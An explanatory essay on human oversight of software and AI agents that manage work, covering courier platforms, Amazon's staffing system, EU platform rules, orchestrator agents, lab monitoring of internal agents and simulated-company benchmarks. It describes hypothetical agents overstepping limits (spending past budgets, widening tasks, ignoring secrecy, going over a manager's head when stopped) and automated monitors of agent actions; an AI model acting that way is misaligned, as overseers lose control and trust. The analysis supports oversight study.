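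One rule written in advance can govern thousands of decisions, but people aren't reliably good at writing such rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by a researcher named Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review the actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

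People also need to be able to reject more than a single action. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that permission systems should distinguish rejecting an action from rejecting a whole approach, and shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A manager who refuses a three-year contract with one strawberry grower may find a similar contract with another grower in her queue the next day. If she objected to long contracts in general, she has to be able to say so once and have the system apply that to later contracts.

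She also has to keep track of the plan that the individual decisions add up to. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that agreeing on each output isn't enough when an agent keeps revising its plans, and that people can share an understanding with the agent while losing real oversight of it. Their argument is theoretical, but this could happen in the chain. The manager might approve a slightly cheaper grower, a slightly smaller order and a slightly longer delivery time, each for good reasons, and end up with worse fruit in a business that had bet on fresh fruit.

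Finally, she needs to know why the existing rules are there. Suppose the agent proposes relaxing the stock-out limit on strawberries and cutting the weekly order from 22,600 punnets to 19,100. It correctly calculates that strawberry profit would rise by more than $3,000 a week. But the limit was there to keep customers who might otherwise shop elsewhere, and the strawberry figures don't include the effect of losing them. If she doesn't know this, she has every reason to approve the proposal.

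## Software that already manages human workers

Millions of people already take instructions from software. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers, began in ride-hailing and food delivery. Companies now also use it in warehouses, cleaning, care work and translation. It is the nearest precedent for AI that runs part of a business, but it reverses the proposed division of work by having people do bounded tasks that software manages.

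### One evening's deliveries

Suppose the grocery chain sends out its online orders through a platform, a company whose app passes jobs to self-employed couriers. One courier logs on at five o'clock, and her phone shows an offer of $5 to collect a bag from a nearby shop. She has 30 seconds to decide, without seeing the customer's address. She accepts, and the app gives her the address, a route and an arrival time, and tracks her position as she cycles. The customer gives her three stars out of five. The app then offers her a $15 bonus if she completes 12 deliveries by nine. A week later, her average rating drops below the platform's minimum and she can't log on, all without her having spoken to anyone at the platform.

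*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews the research on this kind of management and identifies six forms of control. Employers use two to direct workers, two to evaluate them and two to discipline them.

| Purpose | Form of control | In the courier's week |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Restricting | The offer leaves out the address and expires after 30 seconds |
| Directing | Recommending | The app suggests a route |
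| Evaluating | Recording | The app logs her position and speed |
| Evaluating | Rating | Customers give her stars |
| Disciplining | Replacing | The platform closes her account and other couriers get her orders |
| Disciplining | Rewarding | The app offers a bonus for 12 deliveries |

Human supervisors did all of this before, but they could not watch every minute of every worker's shift or change the pay for each job.

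The early field studies were small. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, introduced the term "algorithmic management" and interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers. The drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride. They were more willing to take an odd assignment if they understood the reason for it, and some switched off the app to avoid areas where they didn't want to work. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, spent nine months studying Uber drivers, partly through their online forums. Uber described the drivers as entrepreneurs, but it controlled them indirectly by controlling what they knew. For example, they had to accept rides without seeing the destination. Uber now shows many drivers the destination and fare in advance.

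Drivers can usually refuse a ride. But in Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries, drivers described accepting rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Although the drivers had the formal authority to refuse, whoever set the consequences held much of the real authority.

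### Which goal each party has

Each of the courier's jobs is a bounded task with a finishing condition, a deadline and a price. The software that assigns the jobs has no finishing condition and continuously optimizes a measure for the whole fleet, such as the total time couriers take to reach the shops. A new order arrives before it has dealt with the last one.

Suppose two couriers are free and two orders come in. The table gives the minutes each courier would need to reach each order.

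| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Courier A | 2 | 4 |
| Courier B | 3 | 9 |

Courier A is nearest to both orders. If she takes order 1, the closer one, courier B has to take order 2, and their travel time totals 11 minutes. If the software sends A to order 2 and B to order 1, the total is 7. This is right for the fleet, but A only sees that the app sent her past a closer shop. She travels two extra minutes, probably without pay.

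The company decides what the measure includes, and what it leaves out can matter more than how it does the calculation. Suppose customers place 60 orders an hour, and each order takes a courier 20 minutes and pays $5.

| Couriers logged on | Share of their time spent on orders | Earnings per courier per hour | Platform's bill per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | $12.00 | $300 |
| 30 | 67% | $10.00 | $300 |
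| 40 | 50% | $7.50 | $300 |

The platform pays nothing extra when more couriers are waiting, and deliveries get faster because the nearest free courier is closer. If the free couriers are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. When 20 couriers are busy, going from 25 couriers to 40 raises the free ones from 5 to 20, which halves that distance. A system that minimizes delivery time at the lowest cost to the platform would therefore attract as many couriers as it could. This is the same problem as with the invoice agent that isn't charged for idle machines, except that the idle resources are people.

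Workers in several countries described waiting without pay for 30% to 50% of their working hours, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The same report cites a survey of more than 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Human Rights Watch campaigns for stronger rules, but French public research institutes and the charity Médecins du Monde conducted the survey. Low pay per order and high costs also contribute to the low earnings, along with unpaid waiting.

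Here people do the bounded tasks while software pursues the continuing aim. Only a handful of executives and engineers still hold the open-ended goal of profit. They choose the measure the software optimizes and change it when profits disappoint. The dispatchers and supervisors who once turned that goal into daily instructions have much less to do, or their jobs no longer exist.

Logistics warehouses had about 10 workers per supervisor in 2012 and almost twice as many by 2020, according to US labour statistics reported by BloombergQuint. The article attributes the change to automation, though cost-cutting could have had the same effect. A supervisor who spent her whole 40-hour week on her team would have gone from four hours per worker to about two.

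### How common it is

The OECD's 2025 paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* reports the widest survey of employers, covering more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. About 90% of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of about 80% in the four European countries and about 40% in Japan.

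These figures cover much more than dispatch apps. They include any firm whose managers use software that fully or partly automates something a manager used to do, even just a program that records working hours. The figures show that the basic tools for algorithmic management are nearly everywhere in American business, but they don't show that software runs most workplaces.

Most of the surveyed managers who used the tools thought the software improved their decisions, but nearly two thirds had at least one concern about trusting it. Just over a quarter said it was unclear who was accountable if the tool made a wrong decision, and a similar share couldn't easily follow its logic. About as many worried that it didn't protect workers' health well enough. A manager who can't follow a tool's logic is in the same position as the grocery chain's manager who knows only what the purchasing agent tells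 her. The survey didn't cover the people being managed, who might have been less positive.

Newer data from workers cover a narrower group, those who work through platforms. In November 2026, Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reported that over 40% of them experienced intrusive surveillance, limited autonomy and game-like incentives, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The European Commission estimates that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms.

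### Amazon's three-minute staffing plan

Amazon has long used software to set the pace of warehouse work. An investigation by the US Senate HELP Committee, which covers labour, described time limits for each task, limits on idle time and daily tracking of both. In 2026 the company was testing software that also decided where people should work, according to internal documents seen by Business Insider.

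The main system, Full Facility Load Balancing, uses package volumes and forecasts to find which parts of a warehouse have too many or too few people, and recommends whom to move. It recalculates about every three minutes. Amazon projected internally that wide use of the system would save nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish account of the documents. The savings come to about $28 an hour, and the hours equal roughly 3,500 full-time jobs. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that Amazon called these numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

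Many managers didn't follow the recommendations. Business Insider's second report, in July, drew on messages in which managers asked engineers to turn the system off. Shortly after a pilot began, one asked for it to be switched off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to disable enforcement temporarily, according to Newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek summary of the report.

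Their complaints were specific. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* lists several of them:

- The system pulled people away after a brief dip in packages, although the volume could recover minutes later.
- It took workers from critical areas, and some packages then went round the warehouse several times.
- It left people with nothing to do while different programs synchronized.
- It didn't know what each person was good at. One manager asked whether it understood that a man 1.90 metres tall was better at chasing packages than a 67-year-old woman who weighed less than 45 kilos.

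The complaint about brief dips is plausible. If a station gets an average of 30 packages every three minutes and they arrive at random, the standard deviation is the square root of 30, or about 5.5, so the count will often be 18% above or below average by chance. Over half an hour the station gets about 300 packages, and chance variation is only about 6%. Software that moved people in response to three-minute counts would often react to noise, and each move takes walking time. Amazon's system also uses forecasts, which should help, but the managers thought it still overreacted.

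Some managers also had their own reasons for overruling the software. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, Amazon's documents describe warehouses that kept more staff than they needed, hid hours by editing time records and exploited loopholes in the system. A manager who overrules the software may have information the software lacks, or she may prefer to have spare staff.

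Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations weren't enough and made enforcement the goal for 2026. They argued in their documents that nobody could measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers had to follow it. This is partly right. If managers reject the recommendations they think are bad, the company never finds out how those would have turned out, and the ones they accept make the software look better than it is. But this justifies a temporary experiment more than permanent enforcement. Amazon could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts, let managers decide on the others, and compare the hours worked and the packages delayed.

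Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July report was wrong. A spokesperson said the company was testing the technology at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. The spokesperson also said the documents were early planning material that did not reflect how the system now worked. Business Insider relied on selected messages, which can't show how many managers objected. Still, Amazon's statement that managers make the final decisions seems inconsistent with a written goal of enforcement, unless the company has dropped that goal.

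### What European law keeps for a person

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically, without properly informing them or providing adequate human review. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. EU privacy law already restricted decisions made solely by automated systems that significantly affected people.

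Uber said it would appeal. It denies ever using an automated system to deactivate drivers permanently, and it argues that the fine is excessive because few drivers were affected. Mint's *Uber fined ₹9,226 crore over driver account suspensions without human review* reports that Uber put the number deactivated for low ratings across Europe in 2021 at 126. But such a low number also weakens Uber's case. At about one driver every three days, a single employee could have examined every case thoroughly, unlike the purchasing manager with 1,500 proposals a week. The figure leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have been much more common.

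Review also seems to find a lot of mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third had been deactivated and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey doesn't show whether human managers would have made fewer mistakes. Suppose half of a platform's deactivations are wrong, and each wrong one costs a courier $800 in lost earnings before it is corrected. A half-hour review that costs the platform $20 then saves couriers $400 on average. The platform saves very little, because another courier takes the orders, so it has a financial reason to pay for the review only if the law gives it one.

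The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, or any decision that harms the worker as much. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, give them the training and authority to override those systems, and not punish them for doing so. Workers can ask for an explanation of automated decisions and a review of the important ones, and platforms must answer review requests within two weeks. Platforms may not use software to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations.

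Most of these protections cover self-employed couriers as well as employees. The directive also makes it easier for couriers to be classified as employees. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, the law will presume they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise.

The software may still offer jobs, set the price of each one and rank the couriers, as long as the platform meets the rules on oversight and explanation. A platform could therefore keep a courier's account open and send her almost no offers. She could argue that this does as much harm as closing her account, but courts will have to decide when it does. The platform must tell workers the main parameters its system uses and how much weight each has, and must consult their representatives before major changes, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement about what the system should maximize.

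Requiring a person to make the decision helps only if they consider it carefully. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's draft guidance on human intervention requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when warranted, so approving decisions without reviewing them does not qualify. That is the right standard, but as with Claude Code's approvals, inspectors couldn't tell from a high approval rate whether anyone was reading the cases. They could insert a few deliberately wrong cases, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewers reject.

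EU directives generally take effect through national laws, and states had until 2 December 2026 to pass those required by the Platform Work Directive. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. The other 23 states missed it, though Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employee status. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Spain and Belgium already presumed that platform workers were employees, according to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*. In late November, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft law.

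The Commission can take states that miss the deadline for a directive to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting because they hope the EU will weaken the platform work rules, as employers' groups have asked it to. For now, most couriers in the EU don't have the platform work directive's guarantee that a person will decide whether they lose their work, though they are covered by the older privacy law under which the Dutch authority fined Uber.

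The directive wouldn't have helped Amazon's managers. Their pilot was in the United States, and the directive covers platforms that organize work at a customer's request, which probably excludes an ordinary warehouse.

### From dispatch software to AI agents

Bounded tasks can go to people as well as to machines. Companies gave software the ongoing goal where a number could stand in for it and results came back within minutes. People kept the tasks that software couldn't do, such as carrying groceries up the stairs. Language-model agents can work with supplier emails, complaints and other material that nobody has turned into a number, so companies could give them ongoing goals in many more kinds of work. A few companies have already let such agents hire and direct staff.

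The pressure to remove human overrides will probably carry over as well. Amazon's planners saw managers' discretion as one reason the software fell short, and any company could make the same argument about an agent whose supervisors keep correcting it. The argument is stronger if the supervisors are sometimes lazy or self-interested, as some of Amazon's managers apparently were.

The software's harmlessness when somebody wants to stop it carries over much less well to AI agents. Dispatch systems often use machine learning to predict travel times or demand, but engineers choose what the systems optimize and which actions they can take, such as making an offer or changing a price. The systems don't plan ways around obstacles. When Amazon's managers complained, a product manager could turn off enforcement within minutes, and the software had no means of responding. An agent with an email account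 and a budget might write to the manager's boss or find another way to move the workers. A decade of dispatch software that people could always switch off is therefore weak evidence about agents that can make plans.

Narrow rules also cause harm, and agents might do better. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalized riders by cutting their access to shifts when they missed work, regardless of the reason, including illness or strikes. A language model could take a rider's explanation into account, although riders would soon learn which explanations worked.

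A language model's decision would be harder to explain. Deliveroo could in principle have listed the factors in its ranking and their weights, as the directive now requires platforms to do, but a language model has no such list. It could write the rider a clear and sympathetic letter about why it had cut her shifts, but nobody could be sure that those reasons had produced the decision.

Workers have been one of the main checks on these systems. French drivers' complaints led to Uber's fine, Italian unions took Deliveroo to court, and Amazon's managers got enforcement switched off because they could see packages going round in circles. They noticed the faults because the faults made their own work worse. If a company replaced its couriers with robots and its warehouse managers with AI agents, the dispatch software could make the same mistakes with no workers to complain about them.

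## AI that plans, assigns and checks the work of other AI

Dispatch software chooses who does each job, but engineers decide beforehand what counts as a job. An orchestrator splits a job among other agents, deciding both what the smaller jobs are and which agent does each one. In the grocery chain, it would do much of the work of the head of the fruit department.

### The orchestrator's loop

Suppose the chain's purchasing manager asks an orchestrator to find a second strawberry grower by Friday. The orchestrator may spend up to $50 on computing, and the current grower must not find out about the search.

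Any agent built on a language model works in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. The software around the model, which they call the harness, carries out the actions and can hold some for a person's approval. An orchestrator's actions are mostly instructions to other agents, so its loop has more steps.

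| Step | In the strawberry job | How the job can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Read the goal | Find a second grower by Friday | The orchestrator takes "find" to include signing a contract |
| Split it | Prices, quality, delivery and references | It adds a check of the present grower's finances |
| Write instructions | One agent gets a list of growers and a form to fill in | The instructions leave out the need for secrecy |
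| Assign | Four subagents start work | Each may start subagents of its own |
| Collect | Quotes and references come back | A grower asks for the chain's sales figures, and a subagent starts compiling them |
| Check | The orchestrator compares each quote with the form | It accepts a complete form with a wrong price in it |
| Reassign | A new subagent looks for a missing delivery cost | The second attempt gets a bigger budget |
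| Stop | The manager receives a shortlist | The search continues because a better grower may exist |

Human managers make these mistakes too, but an orchestrator can make several of them in an hour while the manager is in a meeting.

A limit is most easily lost when subagents delegate further. If the orchestrator starts four subagents, each of those starts four, and each of those starts four more, 85 agents are working on strawberries. A single $50 limit shared by all of them caps their total spending at $50. If each agent receives its own copy of the limit, they can spend $4,250 in total without any agent exceeding its limit.

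A stopping rule can sound businesslike and still fail. Suppose growers' prices are spread evenly between $1.80 and $2.20 a punnet, each quote costs the chain $2 of computing, and the winner will supply 22,600 punnets a week for a year. The lowest of n quotes averages $1.80 + $0.40/(n + 1). An orchestrator that asks for quotes until another would save less than $2 will stop after 484. The $50 limit would stop it at 25, but its own figures would easily justify a bigger budget, and those figures leave out the time spent quoting by several hundred growers who will never sell the chain anything.

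### Passing authority down the chain

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, proposes rules for this kind of work. They treat delegation as splitting up a job, handing over authority and responsibility, and establishing who answers for the result. They want every assignment to define the agent's role, the resources it may use, how often it reports and which certificates prove that it can do the work.

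They distinguish atomic execution, in which an agent does a narrow job to a strict specification, from open-ended delegation, in which an agent may break up the objective and pursue sub-goals. "Open-ended" here describes the agent's freedom over means, so an open-ended delegation can still serve a bounded goal, such as finding one grower. Delegation can also be recursive, when an agent's job is to find other agents and assign them work.

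The main safeguard Tomašev and colleagues propose is "contract-first decomposition". An orchestrator may hand over a piece of work only if somebody can check the result precisely. Otherwise it has to keep splitting the work until the pieces match the checks available. This suits prices and delivery times much better than the question of whether a grower would stand by the chain in a bad summer. An orchestrator could split that question into years in business and past contracts honoured, and a grower could pass both checks but still let the chain down. Tomašev and colleagues allow for some of this. They expect orchestrators to reserve certain pieces for people, and they say that highly subjective tasks need a person to specify what is wanted.

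Long chains of delegation cause trouble even when every agent is obedient. Management scholars use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an AI agent's zone covers nearly everything its safety training doesn't forbid, so a small misunderstanding at the top can pass through the whole chain. In the strawberry job, the orchestrator tells one subagent to collect quotes from every grower in the region. That subagent tells another to send the emails, and one goes to the current grower's brother. Each instruction looked harmless to the agent that received it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question an ambiguous request, or ask a person, even when no rule forbids it. That would help, although each question that reaches a person adds to their work.

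Accountability is harder to arrange. Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts that software enforces, with automatic penalties for failure. A penalty works between companies because the firm behind the agent loses money, but when the chain runs all 85 agents, it can only fine itself. The purchasing manager is the nearest person to hold responsible, yet she may never have known that most of the agents existed. If the growers use agents too, the chain can't inspect or stop those, and Reid and colleagues warn that failures can then occur beyond any single organization's controls. Tomašev and colleagues don't report a trial of their whole framework.

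### When the AI calls on people

An orchestrator can also assign parts of a job to people. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, built a system in which AI leads the work and calls on a person much as it would a calculator or a search engine. The system stores the person's answers to a questionnaire as a profile. It then asks for help when it needs an ability such as creativity or physical action, when it needs information that only the person has, or when a decision needs the person's permission.

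Tang and colleagues had 32 people work with AI, half of them planning trips and half outlining stories. Each person did two 15-minute tasks, one with the AI in charge and one with the person directing an AI assistant, as is usual. Both versions used GPT-4o and the same travel or writing tools. Tang and colleagues report better results with the AI in charge, and less effort for people on the kind of task that AI does well alone. The test was small, little was at stake, and the model was old by 2026, so the study shows only that putting AI in charge can work for 15 minutes.

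They say that calling people tools doesn't reduce their authority. But the system decides which actions need permission, so the person has the same problem as a manager whose purchasing agent picks the proposals she sees. If the orchestrator didn't recognize that writing to the grower's brother was a sensitive decision, it wouldn't ask permission.

### Who ends up on top

Whether a person directs the AI or answers its questions may depend mostly on which of them knows more. The economist Luis Garicano published a model of this for human organizations in 2000. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs extended it to AI, and Garicano uses their version in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025).

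In the model, a worker can solve a share z of the problems that come up and passes the rest to a helper who knows more. Each problem passed up takes a share h of the helper's time, so a worker takes up h(1 − z) of the helper's time on average, and one helper can serve 1/(h(1 − z)) workers. With h = 0.1, a helper can serve 20 workers who each solve half their problems, or 100 who each solve 90%. This reserves the helper's greater knowledge for the problems that need it. A helper who can solve 95% of problems would solve 0.95 problems on average working alone, but with 20 workers who each solve half of theirs, she solves 9 of the 10 problems they pass up.

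Now suppose AI can be either the worker or the helper, it can solve 80% of problems, and a solved problem is worth $100. While computing power is scarce, a unit of it costs $80, the amount it can earn by working alone. A person who can solve only half the problems does best as a worker with an AI helper. Together they solve 80%, and after paying $4 per problem for the helper's time, the person keeps $76 instead of the $50 she would earn alone. A person who can solve 95% does best as the helper, with AI as the worker, and helps with the problems it can't solve. The following table shows what she adds as the AI improves.

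| Share of problems AI solves alone | AI workers she can help | Value she adds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | $900 |
| 80% | 50 | $750 |
| 90% | 100 | $500 |
| 93% | 143 | $286 |
| 95% | 200 | $0 |

The manager's contribution shrinks as her team grows, and reaches zero when the AI knows as much as she does. Just before that, the size of her team on an organization chart would suggest she was at the height of her career.

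In the model, the effect on everyone else depends on what is scarce. If there is more computing power than problems to solve, and AI can work without a person, people who know less than the AI have no work, and those who know more stay on as helpers. If every problem still requires some human act, everyone keeps a job alongside the AI, and wages become more equal. Garicano gives radiology as an example of the second case. By 2017 AI had beaten radiologists on some benchmarks, but demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record highs, because unusual cases and legal liability keep a person involved each time.

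The model assumes that workers always know when they have failed, but Tomašev and colleagues note that AI models tend to be overconfident. Suppose agents solve 90% of problems and notice only half of their failures. The helper of 100 agents then has half her time free. If the firm gives her another 100 agents to fill that time, ten wrong answers in every 200 go out as finished work.

The model also ranks helpers by what they know, although speed could matter just as much. A helper has to read a problem before solving it, which takes a person a while. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that slow communication and a dislike of work help to limit the size of human firms, and that neither need limit a firm made of AI agents. They also warn that nobody can be sure what such agents are optimizing. Suppose an AI helper that solves 93% of problems needs only a thousandth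 of a unit of time for each. If workers solve 90%, it can serve 10,000 of them and add 300 solved problems, while the person who solves 95% serves 100 and adds five. The firm would use the AI as the helper even though the person knows more. She could still work at the level above it and take the hardest cases, provided the AI recognized them.

In the basic model, problems arrive without anyone choosing them. Garicano adds that choice by including a "packaging cost", the cost of turning a messy need into a task that somebody can specify, check and safely pay for. If AI can produce $80 of value on a task that costs $30 to package, firms will keep creating such tasks until computing power is scarce again, which keeps wages up. If packaging costs $90, firms won't create the task. Orchestrators do this packaging, so they should make it cheaper. If Garicano is right, good orchestrators could protect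 people's jobs, but more of those people would be working on tasks that an AI had defined.

### How far the laboratories have gone

AI companies are useful to study because they have the newest models and staff who know how to use them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (AI does nothing) to AL5 (AI does everything). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level at which Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would also find the problem and decide what needed doing.

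Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At AL4 a person still supplies the aim, which is close to the proposed division of work, so the index shows a rapid move towards that division. Only a rise in work at AL5 would mean that people were giving up the aim.

Anthropic did the measurement itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. The line between close direction and supervision is a matter of judgement, and moving it slightly could change the 26% figure considerably, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

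The same disclosure shows that the checking is mostly automated. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August, and an automated monitor examined every action before it happened. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A separate system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review and sent about 50 cases to people, or one for every 2,000 flagged records. That may be the right number if the monitors are good, but the public has no way to tell whether they are.

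In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the company's research priorities. OpenAI made this assessment itself. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI's target date for an AI researcher is March 2028.

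Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a newer value of its index by early December. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scores on a combined benchmark had been rising at 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors). People were still in control and AI mostly worked as their assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

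This is better evidence than a company's own rating, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. METR also studied the speed of progress, not the share of work that AI leads.

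Staff impressions are much less reliable. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. By Amdahl's formula, that could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress if about 45% of the work ran no faster. The employees may also have been guessing. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's use of a staff survey, partly because METR's own research showed how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

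### Choosing what to work on

Both companies describe people as deciding what matters. According to a gentic.news summary of an essay Anthropic published in June, the company sees people's remaining advantage as research taste, which means choosing worthwhile problems and noticing dead ends. The Decoder describes one future from the essay in which people keep that role and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. In another, AI builds its successors and people lose that role.

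The best reason to expect people to keep setting priorities is that it is hard to train AI to do this. Reid and colleagues say agents have improved fastest in programming, where software can check the result and mistakes show up quickly. Agents struggle with long-range planning because nobody can say what the best plan would have been, and early errors compound. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report a similar caveat from METR, that the acceleration it found might hold only for "well-specified tasks" that software can grade. The grocery chain's bet on fresh fruit might take three years to judge, so 40 years of strategy would supply about 13 examples, each also affected by recessions and new competitors.

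But the directors learn from the same 13 examples. To replace them, an AI only has to choose strategies about as well as they do, and it could study the histories of thousands of other companies. There is some evidence that AI can learn smaller choices of this kind. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps that its models and its researchers chose during research sessions. The best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. These were steps within projects that somebody had already chosen. Still, a long project consists largely of such steps, and AI went from about even with the researchers to ahead of them in only five months.

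Some priorities can't be learned this way because they aren't predictions. In one week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety work. A model might forecast how raising that to 10% would affect the next release and the risk of an accident, but no forecast establishes how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. The people who run the company, or somebody with authority over them, have to decide that. A model could make that decision only if people let it, and a better record at forecasting wouldn't make it the right one to ask.

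This protects less of the human role in an ordinary business than it might seem to. Owners who want only profit have already decided what the grocery chain is for. Whether to bet on fresh fruit, open a shop in the next town or replace the strawberry grower then depends on which choice will earn more, and an AI could become better than the directors at judging that. The directors would still have decisions of their own to make if the owners also cared about the staff or the town and were willing to earn less for their sake.

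## AI agents running simulated companies

Researchers can test whether AI is ready for the directors' job by putting it in charge of a simulated company. The orchestrators in the previous section got bounded tasks, such as finding a strawberry grower by Friday. In these simulations the agent gets an open-ended goal, usually to finish with as much money as possible, and nobody divides it into tasks for the agent. The goal is open-ended even though the simulation has a last day, because no amount of money completes it.

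In an early experiment in 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge's business school had 344 people, a mix of students and senior bank executives, play chief executive in a simulation of the American car industry. Players tried to raise the company's market value without being dismissed by a simulated board. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game and beat the best human players on most measures, including profit. But the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. GPT-4o had pursued growth so hard that it couldn't adjust to sudden shocks, such as a market collapse like that of the Covid-19 pandemic. The best students had kept their inventory low and avoided long contracts. The best executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o and were also dismissed early.

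### Five hundred days in charge

Newer simulations last longer and give the agent much more to decide. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a Princeton study first published in June, put 16 models in charge of a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The score is its cash on day 500, and a run ends early if cash falls below zero.

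In each simulated week, the agent can use 34 tools any number of times. They cover prices, advertising, product development, customer support, computing capacity and negotiations with large customers. The agent can also search the company's records, but these don't include what customers want. Each customer has a private budget and subscribes only if the product is good enough for its price. The agent has to infer customers' budgets and preferences from who signs up, who cancels and what people post on a simulated social network. Customers fall into 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research.

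The company's decisions interact strongly. The simulator calculates the number of new customers by multiplying the number that advertising and word of mouth would bring in by several factors, including the company's reputation, the share of the market still open to it and the state of the economy. If three of these factors each fall by 20%, the same advertising brings in only about half as many customers. Decisions also take time to have an effect. Customers pay every 30 days, research projects take days or weeks, and poor support damages the company's reputation before it reduces the cash balance. Competitors also keep raising customers' expectations.

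| Model | Cash at the end of its best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | Bankrupt by day 59 | 3 |

The other eight models did no better than Qwen. Thirteen of the 16 models ended even their best run with less than their starting $1 million, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The three models that never went bankrupt all lost most of their money.

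The best runs overstate how well the models usually do. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two of its three runs, so its average across all three is about $3.8 million.

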